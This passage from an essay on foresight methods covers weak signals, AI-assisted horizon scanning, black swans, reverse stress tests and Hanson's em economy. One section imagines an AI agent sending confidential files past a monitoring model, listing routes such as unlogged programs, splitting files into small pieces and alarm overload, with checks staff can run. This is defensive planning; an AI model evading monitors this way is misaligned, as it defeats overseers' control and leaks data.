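People use "signal" both for a change in the world and for a report about that change. Hiltunen proposed the "future sign" to separate them. It has three dimensions:

- the issue, which is what is actually happening, and which grows with the number of events;
- the signal, which is a news story, rumour or photograph about it, and which grows with the number and visibility of such reports;
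- the interpretation, which is how well the person receiving the signal understands what it could mean.

Hiltunen draws these as the axes of a cube. A future sign is weak near the corner where all three are small and gets stronger with distance from it. She placed H&M's sale of vintage clothes near that corner and the phone maker Nokia's international expansion far from it.

It is safer to read the three dimensions separately than to combine them, especially when they disagree. Hype produces many reports when little has happened, while censorship keeps reports scarce even after major events. If strength is measured as distance from the origin, where the three axes meet, a rumour that everyone repeats counts as a strong sign even when nothing has happened.

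Researchers also disagree about the term itself. Van Veen and Ortt reviewed 152 papers published between 1965 and 2019 and found that only 68 described what a weak signal was. They broke these descriptions into 30 keywords. The most common keyword, which appeared in 63% of the descriptions, was that there is some underlying event, trend or change. The next, that it is emerging, appeared in 41%. Twenty-three keywords each appeared in 10% or fewer, and no description occurred more than five times. Combining the four most common keywords gives "an emerging phenomenon with significant impact", which fits a strong signal just as well.

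Practitioners' definitions add to the confusion. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 3*, a training manual from the Canadian government's foresight unit, defines weak signals as developments that seem to have a low or unknown probability and could be highly disruptive. That is close to the usual definition of a wild card.

Van Veen and Ortt grouped the keywords statistically and built one definition from the groups. They define a weak signal as a perception of something strategically relevant that is "distant to the perceiver's frame of reference". In the 1980s, for example, the internet may have been a strong signal to its inventors but a weak one to the general public. People may detect a weak signal in their surroundings or create one by combining pieces of information that seemed unconnected.

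Under this definition, whether a signal is weak depends on who observes it. *Weak signals from the future* (Poussa and Ylikoski, 2025), a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, reports that foresight experts in Japan recorded a wish to swim in cold water after a sauna as a weak signal, though hardly anyone in Finland would consider it one.

The definition also exposes a flaw in earlier experiments. Researchers often took their "weak" signals from outside experts without checking whether participants found them unfamiliar, so some studies may have measured how people handle strong signals. But distance does not capture ambiguity very well. The baker understands what it means when an employer stops replacing people who leave, but she doesn't know whether it matters.

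### A scan from start to finish

A systematic scan usually has five stages, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025). A team sets the scope, identifies possible signals and where to find them, monitors those sources, assesses what it finds, and reports to decision-makers. A city's housing department, for example, could scan this way for changes in how tenants deal with their landlords.

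Poussa and Ylikoski advise limiting the topic but searching widely, because changes outside the topic may affect it. The department therefore also collects items about shops, schools and health care. It invites people with different jobs and backgrounds to take part and gives them a month.

Hiltunen surveyed futurists about where they find weak signals and analysed 118 responses. The respondents valued people slightly more than printed or online sources, and rated scientists, other futurists and colleagues highly across many subjects. She warned that futurists who follow each other can develop "collective blindness". Poussa and Ylikoski suggest reading an unfamiliar magazine from cover to cover or talking to someone whose daily life is very different. They also tell scanners to look for things that have happened elsewhere, that few people know about, that make them laugh, or that people find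 hard to discuss.

When collecting signals, scanners give each item a short title, a sentence or two on why it is interesting, and a source. One of Poussa and Ylikoski's examples is a bucket of emergency food with a 25-year shelf life that sold out quickly at the American retailer Costco. They ask scanners to show each item to a friend, keep it if the friend is also surprised, and leave interpretation for later. This test is quick, but friends often take the same things for granted. The housing team records three invented items: tenants whose AI assistants write their repair complaints, a law firm that advertises appointments "with a human", and a charity that teaches people to telephone officials.

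A single item may be a coincidence, so the team looks for clusters of related items. Poussa and Ylikoski advise against obvious categories. Filing the complaints under "technology" and the charity under "education" would hide a possible link, which is that human contact is becoming scarce enough for people to seek it out.

To interpret a cluster of signals, the team asks what has changed, which idea of "normal" the cluster casts doubt on, and what would happen if the change became common. The department has assumed that the number of complaints shows how bad repairs are, because complaining takes effort. If software removes that effort, complaints could rise tenfold with no change in the buildings.

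**Reporting.** Policy Horizons Canada combines related signals into one-page "insights" that describe a change and why it might matter, and later uses some of them as drivers in scenarios. The housing team's page could recommend inspecting a random sample of flats each year, which would measure the state of repairs regardless of who writes the complaints.

This last step gives decision-makers something they can check, because the department can compare complaint numbers with inspection results. The cluster may still be three coincidences, but the recommendation would take few resources to carry out and would be useful even then. This is the kind of first response Ansoff had in mind.

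### Automated scanning

Much of this work is reading, and software can do some of it. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two tools that Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues built at the Innovation Observatory in Newcastle, which scans for new medical technologies on behalf of Britain's health research system.

The first, SCANAR, sends a list of queries to Google News, collects up to 100 articles for each and removes duplicates. It then ranks the remaining articles by how high Google placed them in the results, breaking ties in favor of articles that several queries found.

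The other tool, AIDOC, sorts a spreadsheet of articles, patents or trial records so that the items most likely to be relevant come first. An analyst marks a few relevant items. A neural network converts every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and AIDOC moves the texts most similar to the marked ones to the top. The analyst reads some of these and marks more, and the tool sorts again. In a later version, a conventional classifier does every fifth sort, and an OpenAI language model checks each item against the scan's inclusion criteria. AIDOC moves up the items it classes as meeting them.

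Schmidt and colleagues tested the tools on 12 sets of records from past scans and four from published reviews in environmental health. They hid the analysts' decisions and revealed each one only when a simulated analyst reached that item, repeating this 15 times for each set. The main measure is the share of reading an analyst could skip after finding 95% of the relevant items, minus the 5% she could have skipped by reading in random order. They put the potential saving at around 65%, but the average on this measure across all 16 sets was 50% with the language model and 42% without it.

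In a live scan, nobody knows when they have found 95%. When Schmidt and colleagues added a statistical rule that estimates when it is safe to stop, the average saving fell to 20%.

The results for news about quantum technology matter most for weak signals. The basic version of AIDOC saved almost nothing compared with random order. Adding the language model and the full text of the articles raised the saving to 29%. It reached 50% only after the researchers stopped counting articles as relevant if they were vague, speculative or only indirectly about health care. Those articles had caused most of the errors, and they are the closest thing to weak signals in the data. The tool did no better than chance on another set, about medicines for rare diseases, because analysts had needed information missing from the records.

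AIDOC is designed to promote items that resemble what the analyst has already marked as relevant. If weak signals are distant from what people know, as van Veen and Ortt propose, this ranking will tend to put the weakest ones at the bottom. The ranking suits a team that wants to find every trial of a known type of drug, but a team looking for surprises might also read a random sample from the end of the list.

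The language model was also instructed to answer yes if an article was "relevant or unclear", so clear and doubtful cases got the same mark. A team could easily add a third answer, and could ask the model for two or three interpretations of each doubtful item and the further evidence that would distinguish them. Current models can do that competently. For the tenants' AI assistants, a model could suggest a passing fad, a lasting rise in complaints, or a sign that tenants no longer trust the department. Neither the model nor a human expert could determine which was right, because the deciding evidence may not exist yet.

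A model also can't predict what would surprise a particular department without information about what people there believe. This may explain a result in *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on interviews and observation. Machines did not seem to help experts detect weak signals, because the output contained things they already knew, but novices found some value in it. The machines also seemed to strengthen Ansoff's filters rather than remove them. These are impressions from a small number of cases, and tools have improved quickly since. The same caveats apply to a trial by Miles and colleagues in April 2024, in which Microsoft's Copilot gave practically identical answers to a question about types of early warning for disease outbreaks and one about signs that an outbreak would spread.

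A better model may well score higher on a test like the one in Newcastle. The score would still measure agreement with the single analyst who labelled each scan, and nobody had checked whether the items that analyst chose turned out to matter.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms if early signs of major change are rare. Suppose a team collects 10,000 items, of which 10 are such signs. If the scanner flags 80% of the signs and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, it will flag 8 real signs and about 500 false ones.

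| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True precursors | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other items | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All items | about 508 | about 9,492 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 508 flagged items are true signs, or about 1 in 63. If an analyst spends half an hour on each item, the team works about 254 hours to find eight true signs and still misses two. Even if the scanner flagged all 10, about 98% of its alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be true at the original hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%.

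Screening the flagged items again helps if the second reader makes different mistakes. With the same error rates, an independent reader would keep about 6 of the 8 true signs and 25 of the 500 false ones, so roughly 1 in 5 of the remaining items would be real. If both readers rely on the same language model or training, they may make the same mistakes, and then the second reading adds little.

Clustering has a similar limit. Hiltunen and her colleague Osmo Kuusi distinguished direct traces of a change from people's reports of it. When an asteroid approaches, the spot of light an astronomer sees is a direct trace, and newspaper articles about it are reports. Twenty articles based on one observation are still one piece of evidence, but a scanner who counts articles will see a strong cluster.

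Software may help find weak signals. *Enhancing Horizon Scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argued that statistical algorithms greatly outperform people at finding weak but valid clues in a mass of information. But to learn which clues are valid, an algorithm needs past cases with known outcomes. Fraud investigators have thousands of these, while a team looking for the first signs of an unprecedented change may have none.

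Scanning can be worthwhile even with a high rate of false alarms. A health agency could reasonably spend 254 hours to get earlier warning of an epidemic. Scanning becomes harder to justify if the organisation also takes expensive action on each alarm, so the rarer the true signs are, the more the organisation depends on the cheap first steps Ansoff recommended.

### Whether the signal is there before anyone interprets it

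The calculation assumes that 10 of the 10,000 items are true precursors when the team reads them. Many critics doubt that this number corresponds to anything in the world. Hiltunen quotes one of them, the researcher Pierre Rossel, who thought weak-signal theory rested on an unexamined idea that something, or almost someone, is "sending us messages". He traced Ansoff's view to Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's information theory. In that theory, a sender transmits a message and noise corrupts it on the way, so the receiver has a correct message to recover. But an employer who stops replacing staff isn't sending the baker a message, so whether that fact is a signal depends on what she is trying to decide and what she already believes.

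In *Contextualising weak signals*, Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020) object to the assumption that an issue develops linearly from an embryonic stage to a full trend. They argue that this assumption leaves out the observer's position, and they propose a theory of futures knowledge that includes it.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. In Aalto University's *Weak signals bring messages from the future*, the foresight specialist Dufva describes taking discarded food from supermarket bins as a weak signal "in hindsight", now that shops sell food past its best-before date at a discount. At the time, the same behaviour could have pointed to rising poverty, a protest against waste, or nothing. Sitra's example is a 1938 "TV monocle", a device like a telephone receiver with a small screen. It never became popular, but Sitra counts it as a signal of what could be because people now watch most videos on their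 phones. If a signal may take seventy years to come true, almost any failed invention could qualify. Hiltunen accepts much of this, saying that organisations cannot identify the important weak signals in advance and that their importance becomes clear only in hindsight.

Successful action can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as when officials act on an early report and prevent an epidemic. A team therefore cannot calculate its hit rate simply by waiting to see what happens.

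The best reply is that scanning is meant to change how people think, and need not detect facts about the future. Policy Horizons Canada tells scanners that their own assumptions act like blinders and that they should look again at anything that does not fit. Poussa and Ylikoski recommend using weak signals to challenge what people take to be true or normal. On this account, the Japanese experts made no mistake about cold water and saunas as long as the habit made them question a belief about leisure or health, even if it never spreads in Japan. The housing department also benefits if it stops treating the number of complaints as a measure of disrepair.

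This answers Rossel's objection but gives up part of Ansoff's original promise to protect firms from strategic surprise, since a team that revises its beliefs every month may still be surprised. Success also becomes as easy to claim as it is for a Futures Literacy Laboratory, because almost any odd news item will make somebody reconsider something. The approach also suits some scans better than others. A hospital that asks which new cancer tests will arrive within three years wants a correct list, whether or not the scan changes its assumptions.

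Teams can recover some of the lost discipline by writing down how they will interpret signals before they look for them. *Enhancing Horizon Scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* proposes building a wide range of good and bad scenarios first, then asking what should already be visible if each one were beginning. If the baker writes down that empty offices would first show up as fewer orders for meetings, her order book can provide evidence for or against the idea, and she cannot choose the signal afterwards. The method only works for scenarios that somebody has imagined, and the same paper points out that some possible futures may leave no trace in the present for a scan to find.

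## The case against trying to imagine black swans

Wild-card lists and weak-signal scans are attempts to identify surprises in advance. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) argues that nobody can calculate the risk of the rare events that do the most damage. He advises organisations to stop guessing at such events and limit the harm any event can do to them.

### Exposure instead of prediction

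Taleb illustrates the problem with a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each day gives the turkey more evidence that people care about its welfare, and that evidence is strongest on the evening before the farmer kills it.

The rarer an event is, the more data it takes to establish how often it happens. Taleb estimates that it takes about 3,000 days of data for an event that happens once every 1,000 days, and 15,000 days, or 41 years, for one that happens once every 5,000 days. At the same ratio, a once-a-century event would need three centuries of records from a world that had not changed. People fill the gap with theory, so the probabilities given to the rarest events have the least evidence behind them.

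How much this matters depends on the kind of randomness. In what Taleb calls Mediocristan, no single case counts for much: adding the heaviest person alive to a group of 1,000 barely changes the group's total weight. In Extremistan, one case can outweigh all the others, as Bill Gates's fortune would in a group that size. *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, a paper enclosed with Taleb's testimony to a US congressional committee, tests 43 series of market prices for this. In the S&P 500, an index of American shares, one day in 56 years accounted for 79% of the kurtosis, a standard measure of how much extreme values matter. If daily changes followed the bell curve, the largest of 10,000 daily changes would account for about 0.6%.

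Taleb combines the two kinds of randomness with two kinds of decision. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Mediocristan | Extremistan |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether something happens matters | Statistics works very well (a bet on a football match) | Few real decisions are this simple (a bet on whether a bank will fail) |
| Its size matters too | Statistics works well (how much food a canteen needs) | The "fourth quadrant", where statistics fails (how much a bank could lose) |

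In the fourth quadrant, Taleb recommends changing the decision to limit the possible losses, which he calls "clipping tails". For example, a trader who stops borrowing to invest can no longer lose more than her stake, even if she knows no more about the market than before. He also argues that whoever claims an action is safe must prove it, just as a person can refuse Russian roulette without evidence that the gun is loaded.

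Taleb thinks prediction can also do harm. He told the committee that forecasts lead people to take more risk even when they know the forecasts are unreliable. He cited research by Mary Kate Stimmler, in which people took more risk when given a complicated formula than when given a simple one with the same result. That evidence is about numbers, so it may not apply to a workshop that produces stories without probabilities.

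His data also come from financial markets. He treats anything whose randomness he does not understand as part of Extremistan as a precaution, not because he has found that pandemics or AI belong there.

### What a black-swan workshop can find

Facilitators nevertheless hold workshops to identify black swans. This seems self-defeating, since nobody can list their own black swans. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, resolves the paradox by distinguishing three kinds:

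- Events unknown to everyone. When manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, nobody knew that these gases would damage the ozone layer.
- Events unknown to the people assessing the risk, though somebody else knows about them.
- Events that the assessors know about but dismiss as too unlikely. Engineers at the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres there. The company had not raised its defences by 2011, when one did.

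No workshop could have warned refrigerator makers about the ozone layer. But workshop organisers can invite people who know things the assessors do not, and reopen cases the assessors dismissed.

The turkey's slaughter is a surprise of the second kind, because the butcher knows the date in advance. Asking the right person would therefore have prevented the surprise in Taleb's best-known example. His case against imagining events is stronger when no such person exists.

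A renewable energy project held a workshop of this type in Helsinki in May 2017 to test four scenarios for 2050 in which societies run on renewable energy. The 39 participants, who included energy and policy experts, futures researchers and students, worked in seven groups.

1. The organisers presented current trends that might lead to radical change.
2. Each group received a theme, such as politics or robots and AI. It wrote down how the theme was changing, sorted the notes into clusters and gave each cluster a title.
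3. The group chose the clusters that broke most sharply with the present and imagined black swans that could emerge from them.
4. It discussed whether each black swan would help or hinder renewable energy by 2050.
5. The next day, project staff and outside experts refined five of the black swans and scored the effect of each one on each scenario.

The five were a total industrial revolution, the collapse of the United States, mass deaths from climate change, revenge by the fossil fuel industry, and "digital anarchy". Each was already known to some people, and the organisers conceded that the descriptions lacked the specific event that a black swan requires. They concluded that none would permanently destroy any of the scenarios. This is weak reassurance, because some of the scorers worked for the project that was using those scenarios. The organisers collected no feedback from participants.

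Inviting the right participants may not be enough. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright cite research showing that a group is more likely to discuss a piece of information the more of its members already know it. A fact that only one participant knows is therefore the least likely to come up, even though it may be why she was invited.

In the Delphi method, experts submit estimates anonymously instead of discussing them openly, see what the others wrote, and revise over several rounds. In a review that Goodwin and Wright describe, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. In another experiment, people who saw the others' reasons changed their forecasts less readily than people who saw only numbers, but their changes were more often improvements. Those results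 are about estimating known quantities, so they do not show that Delphi finds events missing from the list.

If a group has dismissed an event, its chair can appoint some members to argue against the majority's view. Study participants rated this procedure better at questioning assumptions than a discussion aimed at consensus. Other researchers found that a person who really disagrees prompts a wider search for information than someone assigned to disagree, though colleagues tend to dislike the real dissenter.

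### Starting from the failure

Other methods start from the damage without specifying what caused it. In a premortem, devised by the American psychologist Gary Klein, a leader tells the team before a project starts that the project has already failed. Each member silently writes down reasons for the failure, everyone reads them out, and the team uses them to strengthen its plan. The method suits dangers that people suspect but would feel disloyal mentioning.

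A reverse stress test relies more on records than on private doubts. In an ordinary stress test, a bank supposes an event, such as a 30% fall in house prices, and calculates what it would lose. In a reverse stress test, it supposes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. In 2010, British regulators began requiring many financial firms to run reverse stress tests.

Northern Rock, a British bank that collapsed in 2007, shows why it can help to start from a possible failure rather than its cause. The bank relied heavily on short-term borrowing to finance long-term mortgages, and lenders withdrew when the American mortgage crisis began. Someone who knew nothing about American mortgages could have found this weakness by asking how long the bank could survive without new borrowing.

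Goodwin and Wright describe a similar method for scenario planning. A team takes one of the organisation's objectives, imagines a worse result than any it has considered, and looks for combinations of events that could produce it. The method still requires a causal path that people can explain, and Goodwin and Wright accept that a team will miss events whose causes it cannot see.

An AI laboratory could apply the same reasoning to a safeguard. Suppose it lets AI agents work on its internal network while a second model, the monitor, reads a record of each action and can raise an alarm. Staff start by assuming that an agent has sent confidential files to an outside server and that the monitor failed to prevent it. This could have happened in three ways.

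| What must have gone wrong | One way it could happen | What staff can check now |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never received a record of the transfer | The agent started another program that nobody logs | Compare the monitor's records with the network's own traffic records |
| It received the record and raised no alarm | The agent sent the files in hundreds of small pieces | Send a dummy file in the same way |
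| It raised an alarm, but the transfer went ahead | Night staff receive 300 alarms and open 20 | Measure how long alarms wait before someone opens them |

The first column covers every possible case, including those with causes nobody has imagined, because the monitor either received a record or did not, and then either raised an alarm or did not. The second column only lists examples, so it can be as incomplete as any catalogue of wild cards.

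The laboratory could also follow Taleb and keep the files off any network that agents can reach. This would limit the loss whichever row was the weak point, but the agents could no longer help with work that needs those files. The exercise starts from a loss that somebody has named, so neither approach protects something that nobody thought worth protecting.

### Asking for surprises

Derbyshire and colleagues, who include Aven, want assessors to imagine more. They argue that adding an "other" category to a risk assessment does not prevent surprises, and that assessors should move as many possibilities as they can out of that category and examine them.

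Their remedy is to ask teams building a scenario grid for "surprising" extremes rather than plausible ones. In their experiment, this word clearly widened the range of people's estimates of house prices, but the results for COVID-19 deaths are less convincing. Participants saw a simple or a complex diagram of what affects the number of deaths, learned that England had recorded 2,989 in August 2021, and gave a high and a low figure for the following February. The table shows the average gap between the two figures.

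| Word in the instruction | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 |

With the complex diagram, "surprising" did no better than "plausible". The large average for the simple diagram has a standard deviation of 124,269, so a few enormous answers probably account for much of that average. Across both diagrams, the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" is significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test but would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test.

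A wider range also does not help if the team has chosen the wrong outcome to estimate. Either Goodwin or Wright ran a scenario exercise for the mortgage business of a major European bank only months before the American crisis. The directors decided that the most important uncertainties were whether borrowers could repay interest-only mortgages and what would happen to mortgage brokers. They showed no awareness of the coming crisis in the United States, and the bank was considering more sub-prime lending (lending to borrowers with poor credit). If asked for surprising values, the directors would probably have given more extreme forecasts about brokers.

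### Beyond "severe but plausible"

The Bank of England requires firms to decide how much disruption their important services can tolerate in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Pescaroli, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Definitions and taxonomy for High Impact Low Probability (HILP) and outlier events*, argue that planners should also consider events beyond "severe but plausible". Organisations often leave these out because they seem too unlikely to justify the expense. For example, Italy's civil protection authorities plan for a volcanic eruption like the one in 1631, not one as large as the eruption of AD 79. Pescaroli and colleagues put the probability of the larger eruption at 1%.

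They propose a detailed definition for researchers, a shorter one for practitioners, and a checklist for deciding whether an event qualifies. The shorter definition describes rare events with potentially catastrophic effects, little precedent and great uncertainty, which may fall below an organisation's threshold for taking action. The team tested its draft in interviews with 38 senior practitioners, who raised no substantial disagreements but supported removing a threshold of 1,000 casualties, because the same number means different things in different places. The interviews show that practitioners accept the definition, but they don't show that using it makes anyone better prepared.

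For organisations that want a number, Pescaroli and colleagues suggest a chance of less than 2.5% over five years. This brings back the problem Taleb identified, because nobody can say with confidence whether an unprecedented event has a 2% or 5% chance of happening. Finland's national risk assessment avoids this problem by leaving out likelihood and rating the damage to vital services. Similarly, a hospital can plan for a week with no deliveries without predicting whether a strike, a flood or a cyberattack will stop them.

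Planning by service also helps when people foresee an event but not its consequences. Some governments had listed a pandemic as a likely risk before COVID-19. Pescaroli and colleagues therefore see its knock-on effects, such as broken supply chains and absent workers, as the unusual part.

### Preparing to improvise

There will still be disruptions that no plan can handle. The wild card management system that Mendonca and colleagues proposed in 2004 allows for this. One part uses weak signals to look for wild cards that an organisation can anticipate, and the other builds the organisation's ability to improvise during crises it did not anticipate.

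An organisation can practise improvisation without knowing what it will face. It can train people to do each other's jobs, let local managers spend money in an emergency without asking headquarters, and hold drills in which the organiser secretly disables part of the plan. The baker could spend a morning working without her oven or card reader.

Improvisation can also draw on imagined events. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by using the lunar lander as a lifeboat. Flight controllers had not foreseen the explosion, but they had already worked on the lifeboat idea after a simulated failure during training for an earlier mission.

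### The cost of robustness

The first objection to Taleb is that protecting against everything is expensive. He recommends holding idle capital, and Goodwin and Wright acknowledge that such redundancy raises costs. A bank with large reserves earns less than its rivals in good years, and its shareholders may replace the managers before a crisis occurs in which the reserves are needed.

Taleb's advice also still depends partly on probabilities. Suppose a reserve costs £1 million a year and would save £30 million in a crisis. It pays for itself only if crises come more than once every 30 years on average, and Taleb himself argues that nobody can estimate that frequency reliably. His case is strongest where the loss would destroy the organisation, because a bankrupt firm cannot make up the loss in later years.

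Preparing for many named crises is no cheaper. Goodwin and Wright found that advocates of a broad "crisis portfolio" had neither compared its costs with its benefits nor offered a systematic way to rank the crises. Instead, they suggest checking whether a major investment is flexible, diversified and insurable. Even insurance usually requires some imagination, because a policy states what it covers. The baker's flood insurance, for example, would pay nothing if the offices emptied.

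The other reply is that people have to imagine something to know where they are exposed. This is only partly true, because they can find many weaknesses by reading their accounts and contracts, such as a loan that falls due next month or a part that only one supplier makes. But people can overlook something they depend on because it has always been there. An airline that listed its aircraft, crews and fuel might have forgotten open airspace until 2010, when ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull disrupted European flights for almost a week. Imagining a strike by air-traffic controllers would have revealed this dependence, even if nobody had thought of a volcano.

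## The case for deriving strange futures by reasoning and modelling

Suppose 100 people in a town have caught a new disease, and the number of cases doubles every three days. If nothing slows the spread, there will be 102,400 cases after 30 days. This figure comes from arithmetic rather than imagination, even though it sounds absurd on the first day, when the town still looks normal. Anyone who doubts it has to say which premise will fail.

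People who favour this approach think strange futures should result from an exercise, not be required by its rules. Dator's futurists start with a ridiculous idea and then look for evidence. Here, the reasoning comes first and provides the causal path to the strange future. Some writers argue from a single technical premise, while others run a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions.

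### How much absurdity counts against a claim

Either method can produce a conclusion that people reject on hearing it. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes the sense of absurdity as a rule of thumb by which people judge an event less probable the less it resembles what usually happens. The rule often works. For example, it correctly predicts that most things will fall when dropped. It fails when people ignore a law they know, as when someone can calculate that a helium balloon will rise but still finds the idea silly. It also fails when people let a vivid impression override general evidence, or forecast so far ahead that familiar patterns no longer hold. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud partly because he had said that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years.

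Yudkowsky does not conclude that anything can happen. He points out that no event of the twentieth century, however absurd it would have seemed in the nineteenth, is known to have broken the law of conservation of energy. (A reader noted that nuclear reactions do break the 1850s version, which physicists rescued by counting mass as energy.)

His boldest claim is that people who dismissed absurd futures over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". Another reader objected that he was considering only the strange things that happened, rather than every strange prediction people had made. A third replied that confident dismissals have very bad consequences when they are wrong.

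A calculation shows how both readers can be right. Suppose ten claims sound absurd and one comes true. One way to score forecasters is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what happened. A sceptic who gave each claim a 1% chance scores about nine times better than someone who said "I don't know" and gave each 50%. A sceptic who gave each claim a 0.01% chance scores about ten times worse than the person who gave 50%. Absurdity can therefore justify a low probability, but it is a poor reason to be nearly certain a claim is false or to refuse to check the argument.

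### Karnofsky's "wild" futures

Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropy executive, goes further and argues that on some questions every available answer is strange. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), he says he thinks AI could set off an explosion in productivity this century, after which civilisation could spread through the galaxy. He calls this view "wild" because it places people alive today at the start of the short period in which an almost lifeless galaxy fills up. He says this made him doubt the idea for years.

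Karnofsky notes that a more conservative person might expect the expansion to take 100,000 years, but on a timeline of the galaxy's history the difference is less than a pixel wide. He argues that a sceptic who says it will never happen must be very confident about the limits of technology, people's future choices, human extinction or aliens. He says signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him far from his view, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop humans too.

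The argument establishes less than its title suggests. Karnofsky gives the sceptical possibilities a combined probability above 50%, so people can think expansion unlikely without holding a wild view, as long as they aren't nearly certain it won't happen. A government also can't treat 80 years and 100,000 years as the same. But if all the views are strange, people can't choose between them by asking which sounds most normal.

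Bringing the date forward to this century requires another premise. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky suggests that growth could accelerate if people could copy or automate the human work that drives the economy.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out in detail the possible effects of copying workers. He assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. This model, which he calls an em (short for emulation), has the habits and skills of the person scanned. He also assumes that ems are cheap, then applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields to one area of life after another.

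Where the theory leaves a detail open, he chooses the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. In *Rah Simple Scenarios* he compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost. The keys are probably elsewhere, but the lit area is a good place to start planning the search. For example, he might start from a century without a major war, even if he expected a war, because adding one to a peaceful scenario is easier than removing one.

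The first result concerns wages. Skilled people can earn far more than they need to live on, partly because it takes decades to raise and train a competitor. An em is a computer file, so an employer with spare hardware can copy one that is already trained. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would then fall to the sum of three amounts:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware;
- the cost of training, divided by the number of trained copies;
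- whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job.

If hardware costs £3 an hour and training an engineer costs £200,000, the training adds £4 an hour when spread over 50,000 hours of one person's work, but far less than a penny when spread over a million copies. An em who demanded £30 an hour would lose the job to a copy of a rival who accepted little more than £3. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which is much less than a human needs but enough for an em to live on without hunger or illness.

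An em's speed follows from the price of hardware. Running an em a thousand times faster costs roughly a thousand times as much per hour, so each unit of work costs about the same, and employers can choose whatever speed suits the job. An em at that speed would experience almost three years between one noon and the next. Distance would matter more to it, because if a person reacts in a tenth of a second, this em reacts in a ten-thousandth, and light can travel only 15 kilometres and back in that time. Hanson gives this as the greatest distance at which such ems can comfortably meet in virtual reality, which is one reason he expects them to crowd into a few dense cities.

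A population of brain emulations can grow as fast as factories make hardware. Hanson explains in Angle's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that this removes a limit on today's economy, where machines multiply faster than workers, so each extra machine adds less. A baker who buys a second oven gains little if she has nobody to work it. In a common textbook model, output is K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is the amount of machinery and L is the number of workers. Doubling only the machinery raises output by 23%, but doubling both machinery and workers doubles output.

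Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks, based on the time factories need to duplicate their own mass and on past changes in growth rates. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts the doubling time of today's economy at about 15 years. Even one doubling a month would make an economy almost 17 million times larger in two years.

### Where the derivation is weakest

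Hanson assumed that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which now looks unlikely. An AI system has since reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, while nobody has emulated a human brain. This doesn't undermine his reasoning about wages and growth, which requires workers that employers can copy cheaply, whether or not they have human minds. But the software must be able to do the whole job. If it does only part, the people who do the rest remain scarce, and their wages may rise.

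Other conclusions depend on ems being human. Hanson expects them to be more religious, more often married and more inclined to rise early, since productive people today tend to be. This correlation may not hold for minds that employers have selected from a whole population and copied millions of times. The economist Bryan Caplan granted the premise but wrote on Econlib (2016) that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". He also argued that employers would copy the most robot-like people, which makes it silly to discuss ems' religion and love lives. He estimated that only about 2% of the book covers biological humans, whose prospects matter most to anyone making policy now.

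The assumption of competitive markets with little regulation is partly a political forecast. Hanson accepts that governments could prevent mass copying if they coordinated worldwide, but he thinks the surveillance this requires would be hard to manage. The growth estimate relies partly on a trend across three eras (foraging, farming and industry), which includes only two transitions. It also assumes that mines and power stations can keep up with the factories.

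Even if every step is likely, the conclusion may not be. The table shows the chance that a whole chain holds, for a given chance that each step holds if the earlier ones do.

| Steps in the chain | 80% each | 90% each | 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 82% |

This calculation is best applied to each of Hanson's conclusions separately. The predicted fall in wages follows from the premise in a few steps, while the claims about em religion require many more. The scenario has hundreds of details and is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but an error about religion would not affect the argument about wages.

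The calculation can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. A critic can make any argument look weak by dividing it into more steps without raising the probability of each one to match. If a 90% step is divided into five equally likely steps, each needs a probability of about 98%. Several chains may also lead to the same outcome. If three independent routes to very low wages each had a 35% chance, the chance of at least one would be 73%.

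### Running a model thousands of times

A computer can follow thousands of sets of premises, while an argument in words usually follows one at a time. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) summarises the modeller Steven Bankes's distinction between consolidative and exploratory modelling. In consolidative modelling, analysts combine established knowledge into one model that stands in for the real system. In exploratory modelling, they accept that many models are plausible and study how the conclusions change from one to another.

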